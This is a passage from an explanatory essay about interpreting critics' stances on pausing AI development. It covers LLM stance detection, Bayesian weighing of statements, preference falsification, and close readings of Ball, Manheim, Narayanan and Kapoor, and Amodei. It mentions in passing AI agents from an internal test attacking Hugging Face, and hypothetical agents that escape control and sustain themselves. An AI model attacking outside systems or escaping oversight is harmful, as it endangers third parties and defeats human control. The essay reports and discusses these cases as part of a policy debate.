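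*Finding Common Ground* (2025) compared six models with an older system that had classified claims as positive or negative with 75.2% accuracy. Only one model beat it, and the models labelled some positive claims as negative. A researcher whose model made that mistake when classifying claims about a halt would overcount the halt's opponents.

Models can also mistake an indirect opinion for no opinion. In an example from *Towards Transparent Stance Detection* (2025), Llama 3.1 labelled a comment about the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg "neutral", but the official label was "against". The commenter had written that her remarks were no less dignified than similar criticism from a conservative justice would have been. Many people would read that as a defence of Ginsburg. If the official label is doubtful, a model's low score may partly reflect disagreement between human readers.

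*Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) found that giving models background information from Wikipedia or a web search tended to make their results worse, because their answers often shifted toward the slant of that information. A model given a campaign group's page about a halt might attribute the group's opinion to the next critic it assessed.

The usual tests also reveal little about how well a model reads undecided or conditional writers. *SICI* (2026) explains that the standard score for one widely used set of tweets averages a model's results on "favour" and "against" and leaves out "none". A model loses points for assigning a position to a neutral writer, but its ability to recognise neutral writers isn't scored separately. None of the three labels covers conditional support, so a model could get a perfect score and still be unable to identify what would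 make a critic change sides.

### Weighing what a writer says

A reader who can't be certain what a writer thinks can still work out how much a statement should change their opinion. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, does this in two steps. The reader first multiplies the starting probability of each possible position by the chance that someone with that position would make the statement. They then divide each result by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%:

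$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{\text{sum of } P(H)\,P(E \mid H) \text{ over all positions}}$$

*H* is a position, *E* is the statement, and *P(E | H)* is the chance that someone who holds that position would make the statement.

Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that a writer opposes any halt, 30% that they would support one on some condition, and 20% that they support one now. The writer then says that a pause is not feasible today. The reader thinks that people with these three views would say so with probabilities of 60%, 50% and 10%, respectively. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 30%, 15% and 2%, which add up to 47%. Dividing each by that total gives updated probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%.

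Next, somebody asks the writer, "Would you support a pause if it could be verified?" and the writer says yes. The reader repeats the calculation, starting from the updated probabilities. The table shows both steps, using invented numbers.

| Writer's position | At the start | Chance of saying "not feasible today" | After that statement | Chance of answering "yes" | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
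| Opposes any halt | 50% | 0.6 | 64% | 0.05 | 10% |
| Would support one on a condition | 30% | 0.5 | 32% | 0.8 | 78% |
| Supports one now | 20% | 0.1 | 4% | 0.95 | 12% |

The remark about feasibility is good evidence that the writer doesn't support a halt now. But it barely distinguishes firm opponents from conditional supporters, because both often say such things. Firm opposition was about 1.7 times as likely as conditional support before the remark and is twice as likely after it. The question about verification distinguishes them well because they would usually answer it differently. If the writer had answered no, the probability of firm opposition would have risen to 90%.

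If the writer said in the next paragraph that nobody could enforce a pause, that would barely be new evidence, because someone who has just called a pause infeasible is likely to say something similar whatever their position. A reader who applied the first set of probabilities again would raise the probability of firm opposition from 64% to 70%, which is too much.

The reader's initial view matters too, though the answer to a good question can outweigh a strong suspicion. A reader who began with 80% on firm opposition, 15% on conditional support and 5% on support now would end at about 27%, 68% and 5% after the same two statements.

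The answer about verification is persuasive only if firm opponents rarely say yes. They might say it more often if they were sure nobody could ever verify a pause, since agreeing would then commit them to nothing. If 40% of them said yes instead of 5%, the final probabilities would be about 46% for firm opposition, 46% for conditional support and 7% for support now. The reader would then need to ask what verification would be enough. Someone who would never accept a halt will find it harder to name an achievable standard, because others could later meet it.

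## Four published positions read closely

A reader who wants to know whether a critic would ever accept a halt should start with the text and leave guesses about motives until later. One workable order is:

1. Quote the exact words, and read the sentences around them.
2. Fill in the six parts of a position on a halt, from what it would restrict to whether the writer is judging its merits or its feasibility.
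3. Mark the parts that the writer leaves unstated, and don't guess at them yet.
4. Look for a direct answer elsewhere, such as an interview or a reply to a critic.
5. Compare the answer with the writer's conduct and incentives.
6. Date the view.
7. State a confidence, preferably as a number.

Exact wording matters because even short summaries change it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) opens more mildly than its headline, saying that the company wanted AI laboratories to "consider" braking. Anthropic had asked for the option of a pause or slowdown, which the headline presents as a demand for a pause.

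Spoken remarks are even easier to get wrong than written ones. In the November 2025 debate that Shapira hosted, Dean Ball put the chance of AI taking over the world and killing large numbers of people at "0.01% or something like that". Eight minutes later, Shapira repeated the figure as 0.1%, ten times higher. The transcript also has Ball saying, "I don't think we need to test drugs before they go into people." In the sentence before, he seems to accept the need for a drug regulator, so he may have misspoken or the transcriber may have dropped a word. Anyone who wants to use the quotation against him should check the recording first.

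The date of a position matters because views on AI can change within weeks. In *The Pacing of the Frontier* (August 2026), Zvi discussed Geoffrey Irving's opinion that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. Zvi didn't agree yet, but was "a lot less confident about this than I was two weeks ago". During those two weeks, he had learned more about the attack on Hugging Face.

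### Why conduct and incentives are weak evidence alone

Nearly everyone in this debate has something to gain. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that some people see the companies' calls for a slowdown as marketing, because a product that could destroy the world sounds impressive. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says companies can slow down without anyone's approval, and that those that ask for government intervention want protection from competitors.

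But if the same leaders had opposed a slowdown, critics could have said they were protecting their revenue. An incentive that could explain either answer does little to show whether a given answer is sincere. Suppose a sincerely worried executive has a 60% chance of calling for a slowdown, and a cynical one has a 50% chance. A reader who started at even odds should, after hearing that call, be only about 55% confident that the executive is sincere.

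Conduct is similarly hard to interpret. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that wants a joint slowdown races just as hard as one that opposes it, because either would lose out by slowing alone. Careful conduct is ambiguous too. Zvi writes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own detriment and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances compel its actions in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

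People may also misstate their views because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). In his account, a person choosing what to say in public weighs the outcome they want, how others will treat them for saying it, and the satisfaction of speaking honestly. If the social penalty is large enough, they support in public what they oppose in private.

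This can make opinion seem to change overnight. Suppose five executives all privately want a slowdown. The first will say so whatever the others do, the second will speak once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. When the first speaks, the others follow, and within a day all five have endorsed a slowdown without any of them changing their mind. If the first had kept quiet, all five would have seemed content with the race.

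Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI endorsed Amodei's September essay within about a day. Their quick agreement could reflect such a cascade, sincere alarm at the summer's incidents, or a wish not to look reckless beside a rival. Once a view becomes popular, pressure can lead people to feign agreement. Zvi sees this risk in Amodei's "Race to the Top", which relies partly on recruits telling other companies why they chose Anthropic. A candidate who wants the job may praise a responsible practice to seem like a good fit, and the other companies may then overestimate how much recruits care about it.

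Kuran's idea is better used to lower confidence in a speaker's sincerity than to dismiss any unwelcome statement as falsified, though it is easy to abuse in that way. Suppose that 90% of people who truly support a slowdown would say so, and that only 2% of opponents would pretend to support one. A reader who thought a speaker equally likely to be a supporter or an opponent, and then heard them support a slowdown, could be 98% sure that they meant it. If pressure led 20% of opponents to pretend, the figure would fall to 82%. The reader should still believe the speaker unless there is specific evidence of pretence, such as a different answer given anonymously.

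### Dean Ball

Ball opposed California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut those models down. The governor vetoed it. Ball supported SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Together, these positions suggest that he prefers transparency to direct control over development. Either one alone could make him look like a general opponent or supporter of AI regulation.

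In his debate with Max Tegmark, Ball rejected a ban on superintelligence and defended liability, under which courts make companies pay for the harm they cause. But when Tegmark asked who would pay if everyone were dead, Ball conceded that liability would be useless. It would also fail after a pandemic that did $100 trillion of damage, because OpenAI could never pay that much. He called extreme risks a classic case "where public policy outside of reactive liability makes sense".

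Policy outside liability can be much milder than a halt, as Ball's own example shows. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which makes it harder to build a pathogen however capable the AI becomes. Ball had worked on rules for this screening in the Trump administration.

Elsewhere in the debate, Ball came closer to accepting a halt. He said AI did not need to be unregulated "for all time", and that the law might one day specify "what you can and can't build with AI". A law against building a defined kind of system is a ban, so he wasn't treating every possible ban as absurd. He also imagined a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote publicly on whether each new frontier model was likely to take over the world. He wouldn't support such a law, but he wouldn't worry about its results. He worried about a regulator with a broader remit.

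Ball joined OpenAI on 6 July 2026, according to *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026), an announcement from his previous employer, the Foundation for American Innovation. Later that month he signed the letter asking for tools to pace AI. In a comment that Zvi quotes, Ball said that he and most of the signatories he knew meant a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate". Someone who read "slowdown" as "slower than today" would therefore badly misunderstand him. If automated research were about to make progress ten times as fast as it is today, a slowdown that held it to three times today's rate would give him what he asked for.

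On 20 August, Ball (2026) set out principles for his team at OpenAI in *Introducing Intelligence Age*, writing for himself and not for the company. One is that a "small but serious category of risks" requires collective action, which should be "as narrow and modest as possible". He considers concentrated power the largest long-run risk, which matches the debate, where he said his nightmare was tyranny rather than losing to China. But he now adds that people are right to worry about what superintelligent AI outside human control could mean for their institutions and their lives.

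He sounded more alarmed in September. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes an essay in which he imagined "self-sovereign" AI agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) covers a post from the same week. In it, he said experts had lost, or would soon lose, the ability to guarantee that frontier systems wouldn't do dangerous things. He said it was time to end the "race" in AI development, and asked whether he should envy another country for building machines it couldn't control either. Exame reports that he called for diplomacy and for joint work on alignment, interpretability, security and monitoring, though ending the race could mean a halt. The article is in Portuguese, so Ball is best quoted from his English post.

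None of these texts includes a condition for a halt, but Ball may have named one elsewhere. An obvious place to look is the second part of the two-part series on recursive self-improvement that he published in his newsletter in February, which discusses what policymakers should do.

Ball's new job at OpenAI makes his later statements harder to interpret. According to Zvi, OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI, so Ball could sign the letter without defying his employer. His alarm may come from the company's influence, from what he has learned inside it, or from the Hugging Face attack, which happened days after he arrived. His preference for narrow rules is easier to trust as his own because he held it before OpenAI hired him.

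Critics have sometimes made Ball's views sound more absolute than they are. A post on the LessWrong forum attacked an essay in which he argued that intelligence isn't omnipotence, and that even a misaligned AI would fail to take over the world because doing so takes capital and involves systems that are hard to predict. The post replied that an AI would only need to be better than people, not omnipotent. One commenter agreed with much of this but said the post should have tried to understand Ball instead of just attacking him. The post's author answered that Ball "totally rules out" human extinction by AI, but corrected the reply after the commenter pointed out that Ball had called it "highly unlikely". The difference matters here because someone might name a condition for preventing a catastrophe they think is unlikely, but would have no reason to if they thought it was impossible.

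A writer can safely say that Ball opposes broad bans and requiring regulators to approve every frontier model, though the clearest evidence is from 2025. They can also say that he accepts some collective action against extreme risks and wants the means to slow AI temporarily. It would be wrong to say that he opposes every halt, or that he now supports one. The chance that he would accept some kind of halt seems to be about 70%, given his remarks on future law and his recent alarm. His answer to this question would settle it: "If testers found that a model in training could escape and support itself, should the government be able to stop the training, and what would have to change before it resumed?"

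### David Manheim

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, wrote *What's in a Pause?* for the 2023 debate in which Belrose and Barnett also took part. Rob Bensinger of MIRI quoted and answered it almost line by line in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*.

In two of the quoted passages, Manheim says that an immediate, temporary pause "isn't currently possible to monitor, much less enforce", and that he knows of no "concrete proposal to temporarily or permanently pause that I could support". He objected that the existing proposals had no clear criteria, that the necessary companies and countries hadn't agreed to them, and that nobody could monitor an agreement. A better proposal could overcome all of these objections, so they don't make him an opponent of halting AI, though the quotes make him sound like one out of context.

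He instead favoured an agreement among countries and international corporations, and wrote that "we absolutely cannot delay responding". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, he suggested an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration that would quickly approve small AIs and trivial new uses of existing ones but examine new frontier models carefully.

The most direct answer is in a comment under Bensinger's reply. The commenter is evidently Manheim, since he refers to the plan that he "laid out". He says that if Bensinger means an indefinite moratorium on larger models, "I think we're agreeing", but that it would need a system of global governance. His view therefore depends on the kind of halt:

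| Kind of halt | Manheim's view in 2023 | His main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An immediate, temporary pause | Against | Nobody could monitor or enforce it |
| One company or country stopping alone | Against | It would lack credibility and help the least responsible developers |
| A voluntary six-month pause by companies | Possibly a useful signal | Companies might keep working and only delay their releases |
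| An indefinite moratorium on larger models | For, with global governance | Regulators could keep control until developers showed that a system was safe |

In the comment, he also explains why he preferred an indefinite measure to a short one. If companies know that a pause will end in six months, they can keep building data centres and preparing data for the next big model, which can enlarge the jump in capabilities after the pause. They have a reason to hold back if a regulator might never approve that model, because the investment could be wasted.

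Bensinger's reply is a good example of careful reading because he separates what Manheim wrote from what Manheim might have meant. Manheim had called a halt by a single company or country "not credible" without assurances. Bensinger thought this too strong, "though maybe I'm misunderstanding your claim". He said a concrete and detailed promise from DeepMind could easily make him 75% confident that it had suspended frontier development, though 95% might be hard. He agreed with a weaker claim that Manheim may have meant, that someone would eventually cheat if the world relied on promises. The apparent disagreement was partly about how much confidence the word "credible" requires.

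He also objected to withholding support from a policy because others haven't agreed to it yet. If everyone waits for everyone else, good ideas never gain support. He advised people to state what they actually believe and rank the options, including unrealistic ones, before discussing what is feasible. If Manheim had put the indefinite moratorium at the top of such a list, few readers could have mistaken him for an opponent of all halts.

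They still disagreed about temporary pauses. Bensinger thought even a few months might give governments time to act. A further comment, apparently Manheim's, uses made-up odds to explain why a pause could backfire. In its example, people have a 50% chance of learning to control AI in three years of steady progress, but only a 10% chance if a two-year pause leaves them 18 months of much faster progress afterwards.

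Judging by his words, in 2023 Manheim opposed an immediate, temporary pause and wanted lasting international control of frontier models. His words aren't evidence that he opposed halts in general or supported stopping alone. A reader can be about 90% confident that he objected to the temporary pause, but only about 80% confident that he supported an indefinite moratorium, because the clearest evidence for that is a brief comment. Both figures should be lower for his views today. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty offers a simple way to test his position because it has numerical limits and inspectors. Somebody could ask him whether it is a concrete proposal he could support and, if not, which part fails.

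### Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, dispute the idea of superintelligence itself. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider normal technologies even though both changed the world. They think AI will probably transform society over decades, as organisations slowly learn to use it, and that people can remain in control. They also think the usual picture of superintelligence confuses intelligence with power, the ability to change the world.

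"AI as Normal Technology" favors making society resilient to accidents and misuse over restricting who can build advanced AI. It warns that drastic measures designed for superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, partly by concentrating power over AI among a few people or organizations.

That is a clear objection to halting AI in the world they expect, but it doesn't show what they would want if they were wrong. Suppose a halt would reduce wellbeing by 1 unit, but would prevent a loss of 50 units if AI were about to escape human control. The halt would then be worthwhile if the chance of escape were above 2%. A critic who put the chance at 0.5% would oppose it, and so would a critic who thought a government should never halt a technology. These two critics would disagree only if new evidence raised the chance to, say, 10%.

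Zvi says people who reject the premise of a question should say so, "but also still answer the hypothetical". He was writing about opponents of the July letter, not Narayanan and Kapoor. He would also ask which limits on AI a person relies on to keep the world safe, and what would make them fail.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that if "superintelligence" has no clear meaning, nobody can say what a government should do about it. But a questioner could replace the word with conditions people could observe, and ask what a government should do if AI agents were carrying out nearly all AI research and independent testers couldn't reliably keep them from attacking outside computers.

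This version also tests how much their argument depends on slow adoption. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test inside the company that built them, so the attack could happen before anyone else adopted them. On the other hand, the attack did little economic damage, which fits the view that AI accidents will resemble those of other technologies.

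Narayanan and Kapoor answered part of the hypothetical in a joint article with Daniel Kokotajlo and other members of the AI Futures Project, published in the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025. The two groups looked for common ground and agreed that a strong form of general AI, if developed and deployed in the near future, would not be a normal technology. They also agreed that a secret, runaway acceleration in AI would be bad and that governments should watch for one. These points of agreement don't establish Narayanan and Kapoor's conditions for a halt, because people can agree that something would be dangerous and still disagree about whether a government should respond with a halt.

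A writer can therefore say that they think AI will probably develop like earlier technologies, and that they oppose drastic restrictions based on the superintelligence scenario. A writer can't say that they would oppose a halt even if that scenario came true, or that they think AI is harmless. A reader can be perhaps 95% confident about their general outlook in 2025, but should stay close to 50% on whether they would oppose a halt in that scenario, and should check whether the incidents of 2026 changed their minds. They could settle the matter by saying what evidence would convince them that AI was no longer a normal technology, and whether they would then consider a temporary halt.

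### Dario Amodei

In one passage of his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", promises that his company "would stop" if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, and asks developers to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". These statements are consistent, though they seem contradictory at first, because they differ in who acts and what those people believe.

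| Statement | Who would act | Belief behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or pausing is infeasible and undesirable | AI developers in general | AI can be built safely | Development continues |
| Developers should slow down | Companies and governments | AI can be built safely, but this stage is treacherous | Development continues more slowly |
| "We would stop" | Anthropic | AI can't be built safely | Anthropic stops |

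A driver could hold the same three views about a mountain road: closing it would be impractical and unwise, everyone should slow down on the bends, and she would turn back if she decided the road was impassable. She can always stop her own car, even if it is infeasible to stop everyone else's.

The promise to stop also shows that fear of a rival isn't enough, on its own, to keep Anthropic going. He gives three reasons for opposing a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. If Anthropic lost faith in the third, authoritarian states might still be racing, yet he says the company would stop. This makes sense if he thinks nobody benefits from winning a race to build something uncontrollable.

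However, his wording sets a high bar for stopping. He believes that it is "possible" to build AI safely, but somebody could believe this and also think that no company is currently doing it. Read literally, the promise wouldn't apply in that case.

Anthropic's earlier commitment set a lower bar for pausing. In an August 2026 letter to company leaders, which Zvi reproduces, Bernie Sanders quoted the company's 2023 commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to comply with its safety procedures. The company could fail that test even if safe AI were possible in principle, because the test is whether the company is ready now. Sanders argued that it was time to pause, citing the Hugging Face attack and the first use of AI to create new viruses. But those events don't show that safe AI is impossible, so Amodei can refuse a pause without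 breaking his November promise.

Outsiders also can't tell how likely the promise is to take effect because, as Zvi complains, Amodei doesn't justify his belief that AI can be built safely. Zvi adds that Amodei "has to take this position", because no other position would justify Anthropic's strategy of building frontier AI to improve the industry's behaviour.

Zvi is right that it is convenient for Amodei to believe AI can be built safely, but that is weak evidence that the belief is insincere. People who think AI can't be built safely are unlikely to found AI companies, so Amodei's belief may be as much a cause of his job as a result of it. His conduct doesn't settle whether he is sincere. Anthropic's postponed training run fits his call for a slowdown, but it doesn't show whether he would keep a promise to stop, because he thinks the condition for stopping hasn't been met.

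Amodei's essay also leaves unclear what kind of pause he is rejecting. Zvi thinks he probably means one in which Anthropic or the United States stops and China carries on. Amodei's reason about authoritarian states fits that reading, but his other two reasons would also count against a worldwide pause. So Zvi asked whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that every relevant country joined. Zvi presumes he would not, but Amodei doesn't answer the question in this essay.

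In November 2026 Amodei opposed a pause, supported a slowdown and promised that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely. A reader can be at least 95% confident of this, since he wrote all of it in one paragraph. It would be inaccurate to say that he supports a pause, that he would oppose a halt whatever happened, or that he wants governments to force companies to stop on the condition he set for Anthropic. A reader can be less confident, perhaps 65%, that he would reject a worldwide pause under inspection, because that reading relies on two reasons he didn't apply to that case. His answer to Zvi's question would settle the point. To judge how far to rely on the promise to stop, somebody would also have to ask Amodei what evidence would convince him that AI can't be built safely, and whether anyone outside Anthropic would help to judge that evidence.
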